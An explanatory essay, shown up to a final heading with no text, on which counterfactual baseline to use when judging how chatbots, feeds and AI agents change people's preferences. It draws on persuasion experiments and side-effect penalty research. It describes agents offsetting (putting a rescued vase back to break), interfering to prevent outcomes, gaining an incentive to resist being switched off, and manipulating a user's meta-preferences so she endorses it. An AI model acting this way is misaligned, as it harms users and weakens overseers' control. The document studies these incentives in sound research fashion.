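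Tappin accepts this as evidence that one kind of chatbot has a different effect from another. But he denies that it shows harm compared with what people would otherwise do about a quarrel, which is often to complain to a spouse or friend. In one experiment, the researchers had instructed the non-sycophantic chatbot to regard the user's conduct as unjustified and morally unacceptable, which is harsher than most spouses would be. The study also found that chatbots endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, but those humans were strangers on Reddit and advice columnists, and a friend might flatter the user as much as the chatbot does, or more.

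Whichever control they choose, researchers randomise which kind of conversation each participant gets, but participants help write the conversation itself. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) imagines a 40-year-old therapist and a 22-year-old internet troll who are both assigned to an uncivil chatbot and will probably have very different conversations with it. Researchers can estimate the effect of the assignment, but they need further assumptions to identify which part of a conversation changed someone's mind.

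This limits one of Hackenburg and colleagues' conclusions. Across their conditions, persuaders who made more factual claims per conversation changed opinions more, whether or not the claims were accurate. But the researchers did not vary the number of claims on its own. Slowing the AI down cut its claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation and also made it seem less empathetic and more human.

### From one conversation to a world with chatbots

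To get from these results to the absent-system baseline, one needs to know what chatbots displace. Let e be the effect of a conversation with a chatbot, and let qᵢ be the share of conversations that replace some alternative i, which would have had the effect eᵢ. The net effect per conversation is then

e − Σᵢ qᵢeᵢ

Canvassers moved opinions by 6.9 points compared with the unrelated chat. If a campaign's chatbot replaces a canvasser in half of its conversations and nothing in the other half, its net effect is about 13 − 0.5 × 6.9, or 9.5 points. Hackenburg and colleagues say future research has to determine these shares. Tappin suggests borrowing methods from studies of what social media displaced, such as time-use diaries and experiments in which people abstain.

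The average effect across a population also depends on how many people are reached. Tappin doubts that many people will sit through a five- or ten-minute political conversation with a chatbot, whereas plenty will watch a 15-second advertisement. If only one person in twenty agrees to talk, a 13-point effect averages 0.65 points across the population, which is less than the effect of an advertisement that moves everyone by one point.

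Evidence on how long the effects last is also incomplete, though less so than before. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, five to ten months after the political conversations. Among the 2,782 who responded, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. In a separate experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. An AI raised donations by 21.3 pence compared with an unrelated chat and by 14.7 pence compared with canvassers. When the same people received a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

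Chatbots may change people more than these results suggest. Each participant had at most a few short conversations on a topic, while a regular user may have hundreds, and nobody knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. The control group could also use chatbots throughout those months, so the follow-up measures how much of the persuasion remains when both groups have access to AI.

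A long trial with a group that never uses AI would come closer to showing a world without it, but such a trial may no longer be possible. According to Nautilus' *AI Might Not Harm Us in the Way You Think*, people who haven't been exposed to chatbots are already hard to find. Gilbert, a researcher quoted there who studies how people hand mental work over to tools, also considers it unethical to deny anyone access to a technology for the length of such a trial. Even that group would still be exposed to AI indirectly, through friends, employers and newspapers that use it.

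The EU's AI Act already relies on a comparison of this kind. It prohibits AI systems from using manipulative or deceptive techniques that lead people to take a decision "they would not have otherwise taken" and that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Tappin could not find a definition of "otherwise" in the Act or its guidelines. It might mean without any AI, with another version of the same chatbot, or with the advice someone would have got from friends and websites. Suppose a chatbot talks a man into a bad investment that his brother-in-law would also have talked him into. Under the first two readings, he might not otherwise have made the investment, but under the third he would have.

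## When the comparison begins: lessons from side-effect penalties

Every baseline that describes what would have happened must split off from what did happen at some moment. The feed's no-action baseline has so far split off on the first day, after which every page is empty. This is a from-start comparison. Designers could also use a stepwise comparison, which splits off anew each time the feed acts and compares the user with how she would be if only today's page had been empty. The two methods can give different answers about whether a page of stories moved her away from the baseline or back towards it.

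Much of the research on this choice concerns side effects, where an AI system changes a room rather than a person.

### Charging an agent for what it changes

Suppose a robot has to cross a room quickly and a vase stands on the shortest route. If its reward covers only the crossing, the best policy breaks the vase. Designers could add a penalty for broken vases, but they can't list everything a robot might break. A side-effect penalty avoids the list by charging for any change in the surroundings relative to a baseline:

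reward at step t = task reward − λ·D(sₜ, bₜ)

Here sₜ is the actual state of the room and bₜ is the baseline state. As in the penalty for changing preferences, D is the distance between them and λ is the weight on that distance. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) uses an omelette to explain how large the weight should be. A robot can avoid breaking a vase by taking a slightly longer path, but it can't make an omelette without breaking eggs. The penalty should therefore be large enough that the robot walks around the vase, but small enough that the omelette is still worth making.

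They compare three baselines. Write N(s) for the state that follows s if the agent does nothing for one step:

- Starting state: bₜ = s₀
- Inaction: bₜ = Nᵗ(s₀), the result of doing nothing for t steps from the start
- Stepwise inaction: bₜ = N(sₜ₋₁), the result of doing nothing for one step from wherever the agent's own actions have led

The starting state corresponds to the starting-preference baseline. The other two baselines both use inaction, one in a from-start comparison and the other in a stepwise comparison.

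The distance D also needs a definition. The simplest version penalizes an agent according to how hard it is to get back to the baseline state, with a maximum penalty of 1 if getting back is impossible. Because a broken vase cannot be restored, breaking one gets the same penalty as breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues prefer relative reachability, which measures the fraction of states reachable from the baseline that the agent can no longer reach. A room with two vases has four states, depending on which vases are intact. Breaking one vase puts two states out of reach, for a penalty of 1/2, and breaking both puts three out of reach, for a penalty of 3/4.

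In one test, an agent had to push a box out of its way. When the penalty used the simplest distance measure, the agent pushed the box into a corner, where it was permanently stuck, because a less disruptive push would have received the same penalty. A feed could cause the same problem with people. A user can't return to her exact state of mind on the first day, because she remembers what she has read since. If the same measure compared her with that day, the feed would receive the maximum penalty after one page, and the penalty would no longer discourage it from changing her further.

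### A conveyor belt

Krakovna and colleagues compared the baselines in small grid worlds. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, who eats it on arrival. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and taking the dish off the belt doesn't slow it down. When the baseline was the starting state, the agent took the dish under two of the three distance measures. Once somebody has eaten the sushi, the room can't return to its starting state, so the agent avoided the penalty by preventing the meal. This kind of interference becomes lock-in when it's applied to preferences. Under the inaction baseline, the person eats the sushi, so the agent had no reason to prevent the meal.

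In another test, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. The inaction baseline causes trouble here because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline for as long as it stays intact. In most versions, the agent took the vase off the belt, collected its 50 points and then put the vase back on to break, a behavior called offsetting.

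With the stepwise baseline, the agent left the vase alone after rescuing it. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing for a step leaves it there, so the penalty for the rescue applies at most once.

| Baseline | Sushi on the belt | Vase on the belt |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes the dish under two of three distance measures | Rescues the vase |
| Inaction | Leaves the dish alone | Puts the vase back in five of eight versions, with mixed results in a sixth |
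| Stepwise inaction | Leaves the dish alone | Rescues the vase |

The agents had a perfect simulator to predict what would follow from inaction. The researchers also tried eight values of λ for each penalty and kept the one that produced the best behaviour, judged by a score hidden from the agent. Real designers would have neither advantage, so the successes may not carry over to real systems. The failures are more convincing, because the agent put the vase back even with the best of the eight values.

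Two years later, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) formally defined interference in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. Under their definition, a side-effect term creates an incentive to interfere if, when the task reward is removed and only that term remains, some policy scores better than the baseline policy (for example, doing nothing).

A penalty for any distance from the user's starting preferences gives the feed an incentive to keep those preferences from changing. The feed is penalized if it shows an empty page and her interest in politics rises, but not if it shows 35% politics to hold her interest at 0.50.

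### Effects that arrive later

The stepwise baseline also has a flaw, because it can miss delayed effects. Suppose an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt. The vase is still intact at the next step, so the agent receives no penalty. By the time the vase breaks, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing at the latest step, so the agent isn't penalized then either.

The remedy is an inaction rollout. Designers simulate two futures, one in which the agent takes the action and then stops acting permanently, and one in which it stops just before the action. The vase breaks in the first future and survives in the second, so the agent receives a penalty for putting it on the belt. The version that Krakovna and colleagues used in 2018 compares the futures at all later steps and gives nearer steps more weight.

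Delayed effects are common with preferences. Suppose that on the first day the feed shows a page that is empty except for a button that subscribes the user to a political newsletter, and she presses it. From the second step onwards, the newsletter closes a tenth of the gap between her interest and 1 at each step, on top of the pull from the rest of her life. After the first step her interest is 0.53, the same as if the page had been completely empty, so the stepwise gap is zero. It stays at zero because the newsletter now arrives whether or not the feed does anything. But after ten steps her interest is 0.850, compared with 0.695 if she had never subscribed. A from-start comparison and a rollout from the first day both show this difference of 0.155.

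The experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues found a real effect of this kind in posts from accounts that people had followed because of the algorithm. A comparison that began on the day the algorithm was switched off would include those posts in the baseline.

### One page, two measurements

After ten steps of the feed that always shows 50% politics, the user's interest is 0.098 below where it would have been with empty pages. The stepwise gaps, which measure each page's immediate effect on her, add up to −0.135.

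The two figures differ because the effect of each page fades. Call the from-start gap g and the stepwise gap δ. In this example,

gₜ = 0.9·gₜ₋₁ + δₜ

At each step, the other influences in her life shrink any existing gap by a tenth, and then the feed adds its latest push. The feed's push of −0.006 at the second step has shrunk to −0.0026 by the tenth. The stepwise sum includes the full −0.006, while the from-start gap includes only the remaining −0.0026.

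So far the two comparisons agree that the feed lowered her interest. Now let the designers choose what to show at the eleventh step:

| Eleventh page | From-start gap afterwards | Stepwise gap for this page |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | −0.088 | 0 |
| 50% politics | −0.108 | −0.019 |
| Only politics | −0.008 | +0.081 |

If designers penalise the from-start gap, the page full of politics is the best of the three, because it brings her almost back to the baseline. A page with 73% politics at the next step would bring her the rest of the way. If they penalise the stepwise gap instead, the page full of politics is the worst choice and the empty page is the best.

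A stepwise penalty also counts both pushes, the slow one down and the fast one up. Their sizes add up to 0.216, although she ends up within 0.008 of where she would have been with no feed content. A user who learned of this might reasonably say that the feed had manipulated her twice, though she might also be glad that it had corrected the first push.

### When should a system undo its effects?

In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues argued that some offsetting is desirable, although the vase experiments had seemed to show that designers should avoid it. They recommended returning to the from-start comparison. In their example, an agent has to leave a house to go to the shop, so it opens the front door. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside.

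With the stepwise baseline and rollouts, the agent receives the penalty for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door, because in the simulated future it does nothing more and the wind breaks the vase. It can't avoid this penalty, because it has to leave the house. Once the door is open, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so closing the door doesn't reduce the penalty. A from-start comparison gives the agent a reason to close the door, because the vase would still be whole if the agent had never moved.

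An assistant can face the same situation. Suppose a journalist asks for the most persuasive posts about a conspiracy theory for an article. If she reads them without a rebuttal, she will half believe the theory by next week. A stepwise penalty with rollouts penalizes the assistant for this effect when it hands over the posts. If the assistant then added a rebuttal, the penalty would count the change from her current path as new influence and penalize it again, even though it was correcting its own effect. A from-start penalty gives the assistant a reason to add the rebuttal.

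But a from-start penalty gives a French tutor bad incentives. Suppose the tutor is rewarded when a student passes her exam, and by then she has come to love French. She wouldn't have come to love it without the lessons, so the penalty lasts as long as she loves it. After the exam, the tutor could reduce the penalty by putting her off French, just as the agent in the vase example could reduce its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt.

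Krakovna and colleagues argue that an agent should not undo effects that are part of its objective, such as the rescued vase, but may undo effects that only came about along the way, such as the open door. They propose using the from-start baseline and designing the task reward so that undoing the objective loses reward. Designers would reward the agent for every step at which the vase is safe, instead of once for taking it off the belt. Likewise, they would reward the tutor for each day the student still enjoys French.

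Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, raise three objections. First, a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore harmful side effects of the finished task. Second, many tasks have no finished state. Third, an agent that keeps receiving reward after finishing its task has a reason to stop people from switching it off.

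The second objection matters most for preferences, because a feed or a companion chatbot never finishes its task. The third is also troubling, because a tutor that earns points each day a student enjoys French has a reason to keep her interested after she would rather have moved on.

Lindner and colleagues suggest drawing a causal graph of the task instead. The agent would leave alone whatever follows from reaching the goal and could undo everything else. They leave open how to do this for tasks without a goal state. For a news feed, it is unclear even which effects belong in which group. The user's interest in politics might be an accidental effect of the stories the feed showed her, or it might be what a good news service is supposed to produce.

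The age of an effect also matters. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) consider short-term offsetting fairly harmless and often useful, but warn against undoing changes from long ago, because people may have made decisions based on them. Suppose the feed's user lost interest in politics two years ago, left her job on a campaign and trained as a nurse. Restoring the interest she would otherwise have had could leave her unhappy in her new job.

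One compromise is for the agent to plan several steps at once and for designers to compare the whole plan with doing nothing over the same period. A single plan can then include both opening a door and closing it. The comparison still misses any effect that appears after the period ends, so designers of a feed would have to choose how long the period should be, such as a day or a year.

### When doing nothing causes the crash

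All of these comparisons except the starting-state one rely on inaction, which can itself be dangerous. If an agent driving a car on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes. Krakovna and colleagues noted in 2018 that, with a stepwise baseline, the agent is not penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would have spilled in the crash too.

A from-start comparison can avoid this problem if the agent begins in a parked car. But Lindner and colleagues point out that it also fails if the agent takes over from a human driver while the car is moving.

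The man who talks to his assistant every morning might become withdrawn if it suddenly went silent. A stepwise comparison with a long rollout measures every conversation against that outcome, so an assistant that slowly put him off his friends might show no extra effect on how much company he wants. If the comparison instead begins before he ever used the assistant, he never comes to rely on it in the baseline, and the effect becomes visible. But if a company installs a new model in the assistant he already relies on and starts the comparison that day, the baseline again includes the withdrawal that sudden silence might cause.

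Rollouts have a related problem, because they simulate the agent stopping after each action. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that jumps and then, in the rollout, can't prepare to land. An AI tutor could face the same problem if it explained a tempting mistake before showing what is wrong with it, as teachers often do. If the tutor stopped after the mistake in the rollout, it would be penalized for leaving the student with a false belief, although it was about to correct that belief. Lindner and colleagues suggest letting the agent continue with its current policy in the rollout, which would include the correction.

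Researchers still use the stepwise inaction baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) adopts it partly because a from-start baseline can penalize the same action repeatedly. The paper's grid world is based on a Chinese story about a boy who smashes a large water vat to save a child who fell in. The agent receives its task reward only for reaching a goal, and a side-effect penalty discourages it from smashing vats.

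In one layout, a person is trapped in a vat on the agent's route. With the task reward and the penalty alone, the agent rescued him in only 0.3% of episodes. Doing nothing would also have left him in the vat, so the agent received no penalty for leaving him there. The researchers then added a second term, which rewards the agent for improving the other person's prospects compared with doing nothing at that step. With this term, the agent rescued him in 99.8% of episodes. In a similar layout with nobody trapped, 99.2% of the vats stayed intact.

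This example shows what a penalty for change leaves out, and that designers can use the same baseline to reward help. But people can more easily agree that someone is better off outside a vat than on which preferences would be better for him. The agent estimates the person's prospects from its own experience, which includes getting stuck in vats but nothing comparable to joining an extremist group or losing interest in politics.

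### Comparing with more than one future

In many settings there is no single answer to what would have happened without the agent. The usual example is weather, where a tiny disturbance can produce a completely different day some weeks later. Lindner and colleagues warn that if designers compare the actual world with one simulated world, almost anything the agent does will seem to have a huge effect. The agent then does nothing if the penalty weight λ is high, while a low λ lets it act but penalizes real harm too little.

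*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) addresses this by comparing distributions. Its test environment is based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid on which cells live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have, with added "spawners" that create new cells at random. An agent has to build or remove patterns without wrecking the rest of the board.

After the agent finishes, the game runs for another 1,000 steps while the program records how often each kind of cell occupies each square. It does the same for a copy of the board on which the agent never acted. The side-effect score is the amount of rearranging needed to turn one set of frequencies into the other. If the boards contain random cells, the score is usually above zero even when no agent acted on either board. It is then about a tenth of the average number of random cells, and it falls with more samples.

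The same method could help with the feed's user, whose interest in politics changes with the news. Evaluators would learn little from comparing her on one Tuesday with her on a simulated Tuesday. On most SafeLife boards, patterns soon settle down or keep churning, so one long run can stand in for many possible runs. But a teenager who joins an extremist group doesn't go on to live all the other lives he might have had, so evaluators have to compare many people instead of following one for a long time.

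Comparing distributions can also hide what happened to each person. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 work, a human walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. Suppose an agent always blocks the human and then breaks the vase itself 10% of the time. The vase breaks as often as before, so comparing the probabilities shows no effect, even though the agent interfered with the human and caused every break.

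Krakovna and colleagues would prefer to compare the agent's behaviour with what would have happened given the same chance events. The agent should let the vase break on days when the human was going to break it, and the vase should survive on other days. They don't know how to make this comparison outside a simulation. Experiments with real users have the same limit, because researchers can't observe what a woman who used the feed would have thought without it, after the same election and the same arguments with her friends.

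### Starting again from the person as she is now

The two main proposals for preferences start their comparisons at different times. Carroll and colleagues' comparison branches off once, at the start of the interaction. Kanwal and Tran's 2026 influence budget also adds up the gap between two whole trajectories, so a system close to its budget limit would have a reason to steer people back to the reference path.

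Farquhar and colleagues, whose path-specific objective gives a system no credit for gains it makes by changing preferences, condition their forecast on the current state. At each decision, designers take the person as she is now and predict how she would develop under a default policy. After ten steps with the feed, the user's interest is 0.597, and ten empty pages from there would bring it to 0.729. A baseline that branched off on the first day would put her at 0.764 by then. (The fixed-state version in their recommender experiment was an exception.)

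In the melting ice cream example, this choice leads the path-specific agent to take the long path for 1 point rather than push a person into the river for 10. If we subtract 11 points for a push, it scores 1, while an ordinary agent, which pushes the person, scores −1.

Now suppose the agent pushes the person by accident. At its next decision, the forecast begins with the person already in the river, so the short path is worth 10 and the agent takes it. With a baseline that branched off at the start, the person would still count as standing on the path. The agent would take the long way round for 1 point, which would not help the person in the river. Farquhar and colleagues consider their agent's ability to adapt to what has happened an advantage in many cases.

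The drawback appears when someone has to choose between agents. In the paper's test, an agent that acted at random 10% of the time earned an average reward of 1.43, while one that never acted at random earned 1. After the deduction for pushing, the first agent averaged only 0.9. A company that compared the two by reward alone would choose the first agent. Neither agent has an incentive to push anyone, but the company would be selecting for accidental pushing.

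A feed that keeps resetting its baseline to the user's current preferences has the same strengths and weaknesses. It serves the interests she has now, which she may well want, but it may also benefit from an obsession it caused by accident. If the baseline is instead how her interests would have developed without the feed from the first day, the feed won't benefit in this way, but it may keep recommending stories that no longer suit her.

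### People are not vases

Penalising changes to a room makes sense because people have usually arranged the room to suit themselves. Lindner and colleagues give this as the reason that penalising change can roughly stand in for what designers want. A person opening an app has not arranged her preferences in the same way. She may have thought about some of them for years, but she picked up others last week or would like to be rid of them.

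Undoing a change is also different for people than for objects. A vase is the same after an agent has moved it and put it back, but a woman who lost interest in politics and then regained it remembers both changes, and may trust her own judgement less. She might also notice that her feed had suddenly filled with politics and stop reading it. The equation in the feed example includes none of these effects, so the page that it calculates will bring her within 0.008 of the baseline might push a real person further away.

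Side effects could also be less worrying if people can resist them. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think for themselves while others pull them in many directions. They compare a stable system to a puzzle box that opens easily when pressed in the right spots but stays shut if someone fumbles with it. The experiment on X partly supports this, since the algorithm changed some political opinions but had no significant effect on party allegiance.

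Unlike a vase, a person can also endorse a change to herself, but none of the distances in this research depends on whether she does. Lindner and colleagues suggest treating a high penalty as a signal to ask the designer for feedback instead of simply penalizing the agent. When the change is to a person's preferences, the system could ask her. But when it asks matters as much as when the comparison begins, because Bob would refuse the conspiracy theories before his first exposure and approve of them afterwards.

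## Where the baselines disagree, and how to choose

After ten steps with a feed that always shows 50% politics, the user's interest in politics is 0.597. Whether the feed raised or lowered that interest depends on the baseline. In the table below, the trusted policy is an earlier version of the feed that showed 60% politics and that the company accepts as safe. The last column gives the fixed share of politics that would have brought her interest to the baseline after ten steps.

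| Baseline | Her interest after ten steps | Influence of the feed | Share of politics that would remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting preferences | 0.500 | +0.097 | 35% |
| No action (an empty page) | 0.695 | −0.098 | 65% |
| Random policy (catalogue with 20% politics) | 0.403 | +0.194 | 20% |
| Trusted policy (the earlier feed) | 0.662 | −0.065 | 60% |
| Absent system (a newspaper, and nobody has the feed) | 0.435 | +0.162 | 25% |

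Designers who use the starting preferences, the random policy or the absent system as the baseline would reduce the politics in the feed, while those who use an empty page or the earlier feed would add more. For the same user, the corrected feeds range from 20% to 65% politics.

The rule for her interest shows where the disagreements come from:

new p = p + 0.1(0.8 − p) + 0.2(x − p)

The starting-preference baseline leaves out both terms, so it attributes the whole change in her interest to the feed, including the 0.232 from the rest of her life. The no-action baseline leaves out only the feed's term, 0.2(x − p). The two baselines therefore disagree because of the term for the rest of her life, 0.1(0.8 − p). If nothing else in her life affected her interest, it would stay at 0.50 with this feed or an empty page, and both baselines would show no influence.

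The random policy and the earlier feed keep both terms and change only x. Write x_ref for the share of politics in the reference feed. The influence after ten steps is then

0.648 × (0.5 − x_ref)

This is positive if the reference feed shows less politics than the feed being judged, and negative if it shows more. The 0.8 no longer appears, so the result would be the same even if the rest of her life pulled her away from politics. Comparing two feeds therefore can't show whether either one pushes her in the same direction as everything else that affects her or in the opposite direction.

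The absent-system baseline changes both terms. The newspaper lowers x to 0.3, and the pull from the rest of her life falls from 0.8 to 0.7 because her friends don't have the feed either.

Better data would not settle the matter, since the example already assumes that we know exactly how her interest changes. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their own examples. The designers in those examples know everyone's preferences and how they develop, but the difficulty remains, so it can't come from uncertainty about what people want.

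### Diana and Bob

Carroll and colleagues argue that people's ratings of what a system does are not enough to pick out the right baseline, so designers have to choose one. They point out that Diana, the tired woman with the AI trainer, gives its nudges the same ratings that Bob gives conspiracy theories.

Any formula that uses only the ratings must therefore treat the two cases alike. Of the eight objectives in the paper, two would have the system expose Bob and nudge Diana, and three would leave both alone. For the other three, the answer depends on which state of mind is used for the scoring.

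The choice of baseline changes the outcome for both Diana and Bob. If designers score by starting preferences, the trainer doesn't nudge Diana to exercise, and Bob keeps his old views. If they score by a random policy that acts half of the time, the trainer nudges Diana at every step from the second onwards, and Bob comes to believe a conspiracy theory.

Many people would accept the nudge but object to the conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues don't insist that this is right, but their argument requires only that the right answers could differ. If they do, and a system might encounter either person, a general formula will get one of them wrong.

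One could object that the model leaves out relevant facts. Perhaps Diana hired the trainer, while Bob never asked for anything similar. If designers included that difference, the two problems would no longer be identical. The paper grants that its result relies partly on such omissions, but doubts that designers could ever capture everything relevant, especially as ratings. The argument therefore leaves open whether some model could distinguish Diana's case from Bob's, but it shows that somebody has to decide what else to include in the model, and that the ratings are not enough to settle this.

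People can't fix the problem by giving stronger ratings either. Suppose the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them. Over three steps, exposing him gives a total of −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, and leaving him alone gives 30. To prevent his conversion, Bob would have to rate the first exposure below −170, or below −800 over ten steps. But the converted Bob could respond by raising his own ratings, and Carroll and colleagues point out that this contest never ends.

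### What people want their preferences to become

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that the proposed baselines leave out meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences. Diana may wish that she liked exercise, whereas Bob presumably doesn't wish that he liked conspiracy theories. Someone may also enjoy a film and wish she didn't. One of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, so as not to miss out on dishes made with them.

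People also care about how their preferences change. Someone might be glad that her own reading made her a vegetarian, but resent the same change if a feed had been designed to produce it.

Ashton and Franklin object to Everitt's counterfactual preferences, the penalty based on a random recommender, and Farquhar's path-specific objectives because none of them accounts for whether the user welcomes a change in their preferences. If a recipe app taught someone to enjoy mushrooms, the random-recommender penalty would penalize this like any other departure from the baseline. A system that avoids all influence could also leave people stuck with preferences they want to lose.

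The objection is weaker against path-specific objectives, which don't penalise changes in preferences. An app trained this way could still teach someone to enjoy mushrooms, but the objective would give it no incentive to do so.

Ashton and Franklin are right that a baseline can't show whether someone welcomes a change, but we still need a baseline when we know what the person wants. Suppose the feed's user would like her interest in politics to be 0.45, because the news keeps her awake at night. After ten steps with the feed, her interest is 0.147 above that target. It would have been 0.245 above the target with an empty page, and 0.015 below it in a world without the feed. The feed therefore left her closer to her target than an empty page would have, but further from it than she would have been in a world without the feed.

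Carroll and colleagues suggest extending their model so that people can rate a change from one state of mind to another. Diana could then approve of becoming energetic and Bob could object to becoming a conspiracy theorist, which would separate the two cases. But once converted, Bob might approve of his conversion, so designers would still have to decide whose rating of the change counts.

### When the system changes the wish

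Ashton and Franklin propose that a recommender should get users' consent before showing them something that would change their preferences. They compare this to film classification, which warns viewers what a film contains before they watch it. A recommender could also show users what it has inferred about them, such as a taste for 1970s musicals, and let them correct it.

But a request for consent has to describe the change, and the description depends on a baseline. When the feed's user reads the second page, her interest in politics rises by 0.021. It would have risen by 0.027 if that page had been empty. The app could truthfully warn her that after reading the page she will be more interested in politics than before, or less interested than if she had skipped it. She might well consent after one of these warnings but not the other.

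Ashton and Franklin also concede a more serious problem, which is that a recommender could set out to change the meta-preferences themselves, after which the user would consent. A second version of Alice's story shows how this might happen. Her request for help with eating well is about what she wants in future as much as what she wants now. In this version, the assistant has learned during training that people end up more satisfied if it soothes their worries about health than if it keeps encouraging good habits. It soothes Alice, and she goes back to unhealthy food without guilt. Carroll and colleagues stipulate that she is truly satisfied, so she would endorse the assistant's behaviour if asked at the end.

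Ashton and Franklin defend meta-preferences on the grounds that they are more stable than ordinary preferences. A fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch but not her wish to be healthy, though a chronic illness might change that wish too. They cite a philosophical book by Richard Pettigrew for the general claim, but give no measurements of how fast meta-preferences change when people use a recommender every day.

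How much stability helps depends on how long the person uses the system. Suppose the user's target starts at 0.45 and closes a tenth of the gap to her actual interest at each step. After ten steps with the feed the target is 0.532, and after thirty it is 0.592. By then her interest is almost exactly where she wants it, though the feed has not changed what it shows. If the target closes only a hundredth of the gap at each step, it is 0.461 after ten steps and 0.544 after a hundred.

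The baselines also give opposite results for her target. In the faster version, her target after ten steps is 0.082 higher than it was at the start, but 0.030 lower than it would have been with an empty page. Designers could ask what target she would like to have, since Ashton and Franklin allow for meta-preferences at any level, but the feed might have changed that preference too.

A wish that a user states before opening the app is better evidence than one she states afterward, because the feed can't have shaped it. It will still go out of date, as other starting preferences do. Meta-preferences are most useful when a person states them in advance, for a limited period and about a particular change, as when someone hires a trainer for three months to exercise more.

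### Combining several baselines

Designers who can't decide on a baseline could use several and sum the results, as Carroll and colleagues did in their recommender simulation. Their four recommenders ranked in the same order whether the baseline was starting preferences or the random policy, so the simulation doesn't show how well summing works when baselines disagree.

Designers who combine baselines still have to choose which ones to include and how much weight each gets, and these choices are harder for outsiders to see in a single combined number. In the feed example, the five baselines in the table average 0.539, so by this measure the feed raised the user's interest by 0.058. If we leave out the random policy and the absent system, the other three average 0.619, and the feed would have lowered her interest by 0.022.

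Combining baselines also requires estimating each one. A company can measure starting preferences fairly well and may be able to run a random feed, but it will have to guess much of the absent-system baseline. Any error in that guess carries over into the total.

A penalty that combines the baselines will also push users somewhere that no single baseline would. If designers penalise the squared distance from all five equally, the best fixed feed shows 41% politics, which is less than the user wanted on the first day.

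Carroll and colleagues also describe a more modest use for several baselines. Designers list some ways people's preferences might develop that they trust not to be especially harmful, and investigate any recommender that moves preferences far from them. No such list will be complete, so designers will sometimes investigate a harmless system. That seems acceptable because an investigation doesn't change any user's preferences, whereas building the same distances into the recommender's objective does, even when the system was harmless.

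### Requiring the baselines to agree

A stricter approach is to conclude that a system has influenced someone in a given direction only when every baseline shows it. The feed being judged raised the user's interest relative to three of the baselines and lowered it relative to the other two, so designers would reach no conclusion. But a feed with 90% politics would bring her interest to 0.856 after ten steps, at least 0.161 above every baseline in the table. All five baselines give the same direction of influence for any fixed feed that shows more than 65% politics or less than 20%.

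This is a good way to identify extreme cases. It needs less precise estimates than a combined score, because designers only have to know the direction of each difference. If a feed has a large effect, even a rough guess at the absent-system baseline may be enough.

Agreement works less well as a condition for releasing a system. No fixed feed can keep the user within 0.14 of all five baselines. If the limit is 0.15, only feeds with about 42% or 43% politics pass. The limit would then almost entirely determine the feed, and designers have no obvious reason to set it at 0.15.

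The veto rule, which requires every version of a person to prefer the system to inaction, also tends to permit very little. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no action passes, designers may want to reconsider whether to build the system. That makes sense when some version of a person objects to what the system does, but less sense for the feed, where nobody has objected to anything and the only disagreement is between reference points.

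Whoever draws up the list of baselines can also prevent agreement. A feed with 75% politics brings the user to 0.759, which is above all five baselines. If the company adds a random policy that draws from a catalogue with 80% politics, the new baseline is 0.792, which is above the user's 0.759, so the baselines no longer agree. An outside body would therefore have to settle the list before anyone sees the results.

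### Letting the user set the reference

The preferences belong to the user, so she has the best claim to decide what to compare them with. She might choose the interests she had last January, the ones she would have with a chronological feed, or the ones she would like to have.

Whether anyone can estimate a user's baseline depends on which one she chooses. If she picks a setting that the app offers, the company can randomly assign some users to it and measure how the preferences of people like her change. If her baseline is who she would be had she never installed the app, the company can only guess. It should tell her so, because a precise-looking figure on a settings page would look like a measurement.

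Offering a choice can also influence the user. The company writes the list of options and decides which one applies if she doesn't choose. The feed may already have affected what she considers normal, so a reference with 50% politics looks balanced to her. If she switches to the chronological setting to see what she would think without the algorithm, she still follows the accounts it led her to follow, as users in the experiment on X did.

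Designers could reduce these problems by asking the user which baseline she considers reasonable before she first uses the system, and showing her that answer whenever she wants to change it. She could still change her mind, and would be able to see how far her view had moved. This works better for a personal tutor or assistant than for a feed that millions of people share, because one user's choice doesn't address the effects that reach her through other users.

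### Removing a single technique

A narrower comparison removes one suspect technique and leaves the rest of the system as it is. Suppose a fifth of the political stories in the feed carry false headlines. If designers replace these stories with sport, the feed shows 40% politics and the user's interest after ten steps is 0.532. By this baseline, the stories with false headlines raised her interest by 0.065.

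The same system without the technique is the easiest counterfactual baseline to estimate. The company gives that version to a random group of users and compares them with users who get the technique. Both groups have the same catalogue, the same election and the same rival apps. The rest of the system still changes people, but it does so in both groups, so the comparison isolates what the technique adds.

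The result still depends on what replaces the technique. If designers replace the stories with political stories that have accurate headlines, the share of politics stays at 50%, so the influence on her interest is zero in the example's equation. The original headlines might still have given her false beliefs, which p doesn't measure.

The comparison also can't detect influence that no particular technique produces. If every headline is accurate and the feed shows a lot of politics, there is no technique to remove. Other techniques are hard to separate from the rest of a system. A developer can delete a false countdown clock from a shopping assistant, but if a language model has learned to flatter people, the developer has to train or instruct another model to compare it with, and that model will probably differ in other ways too.

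### The comparison in EU law

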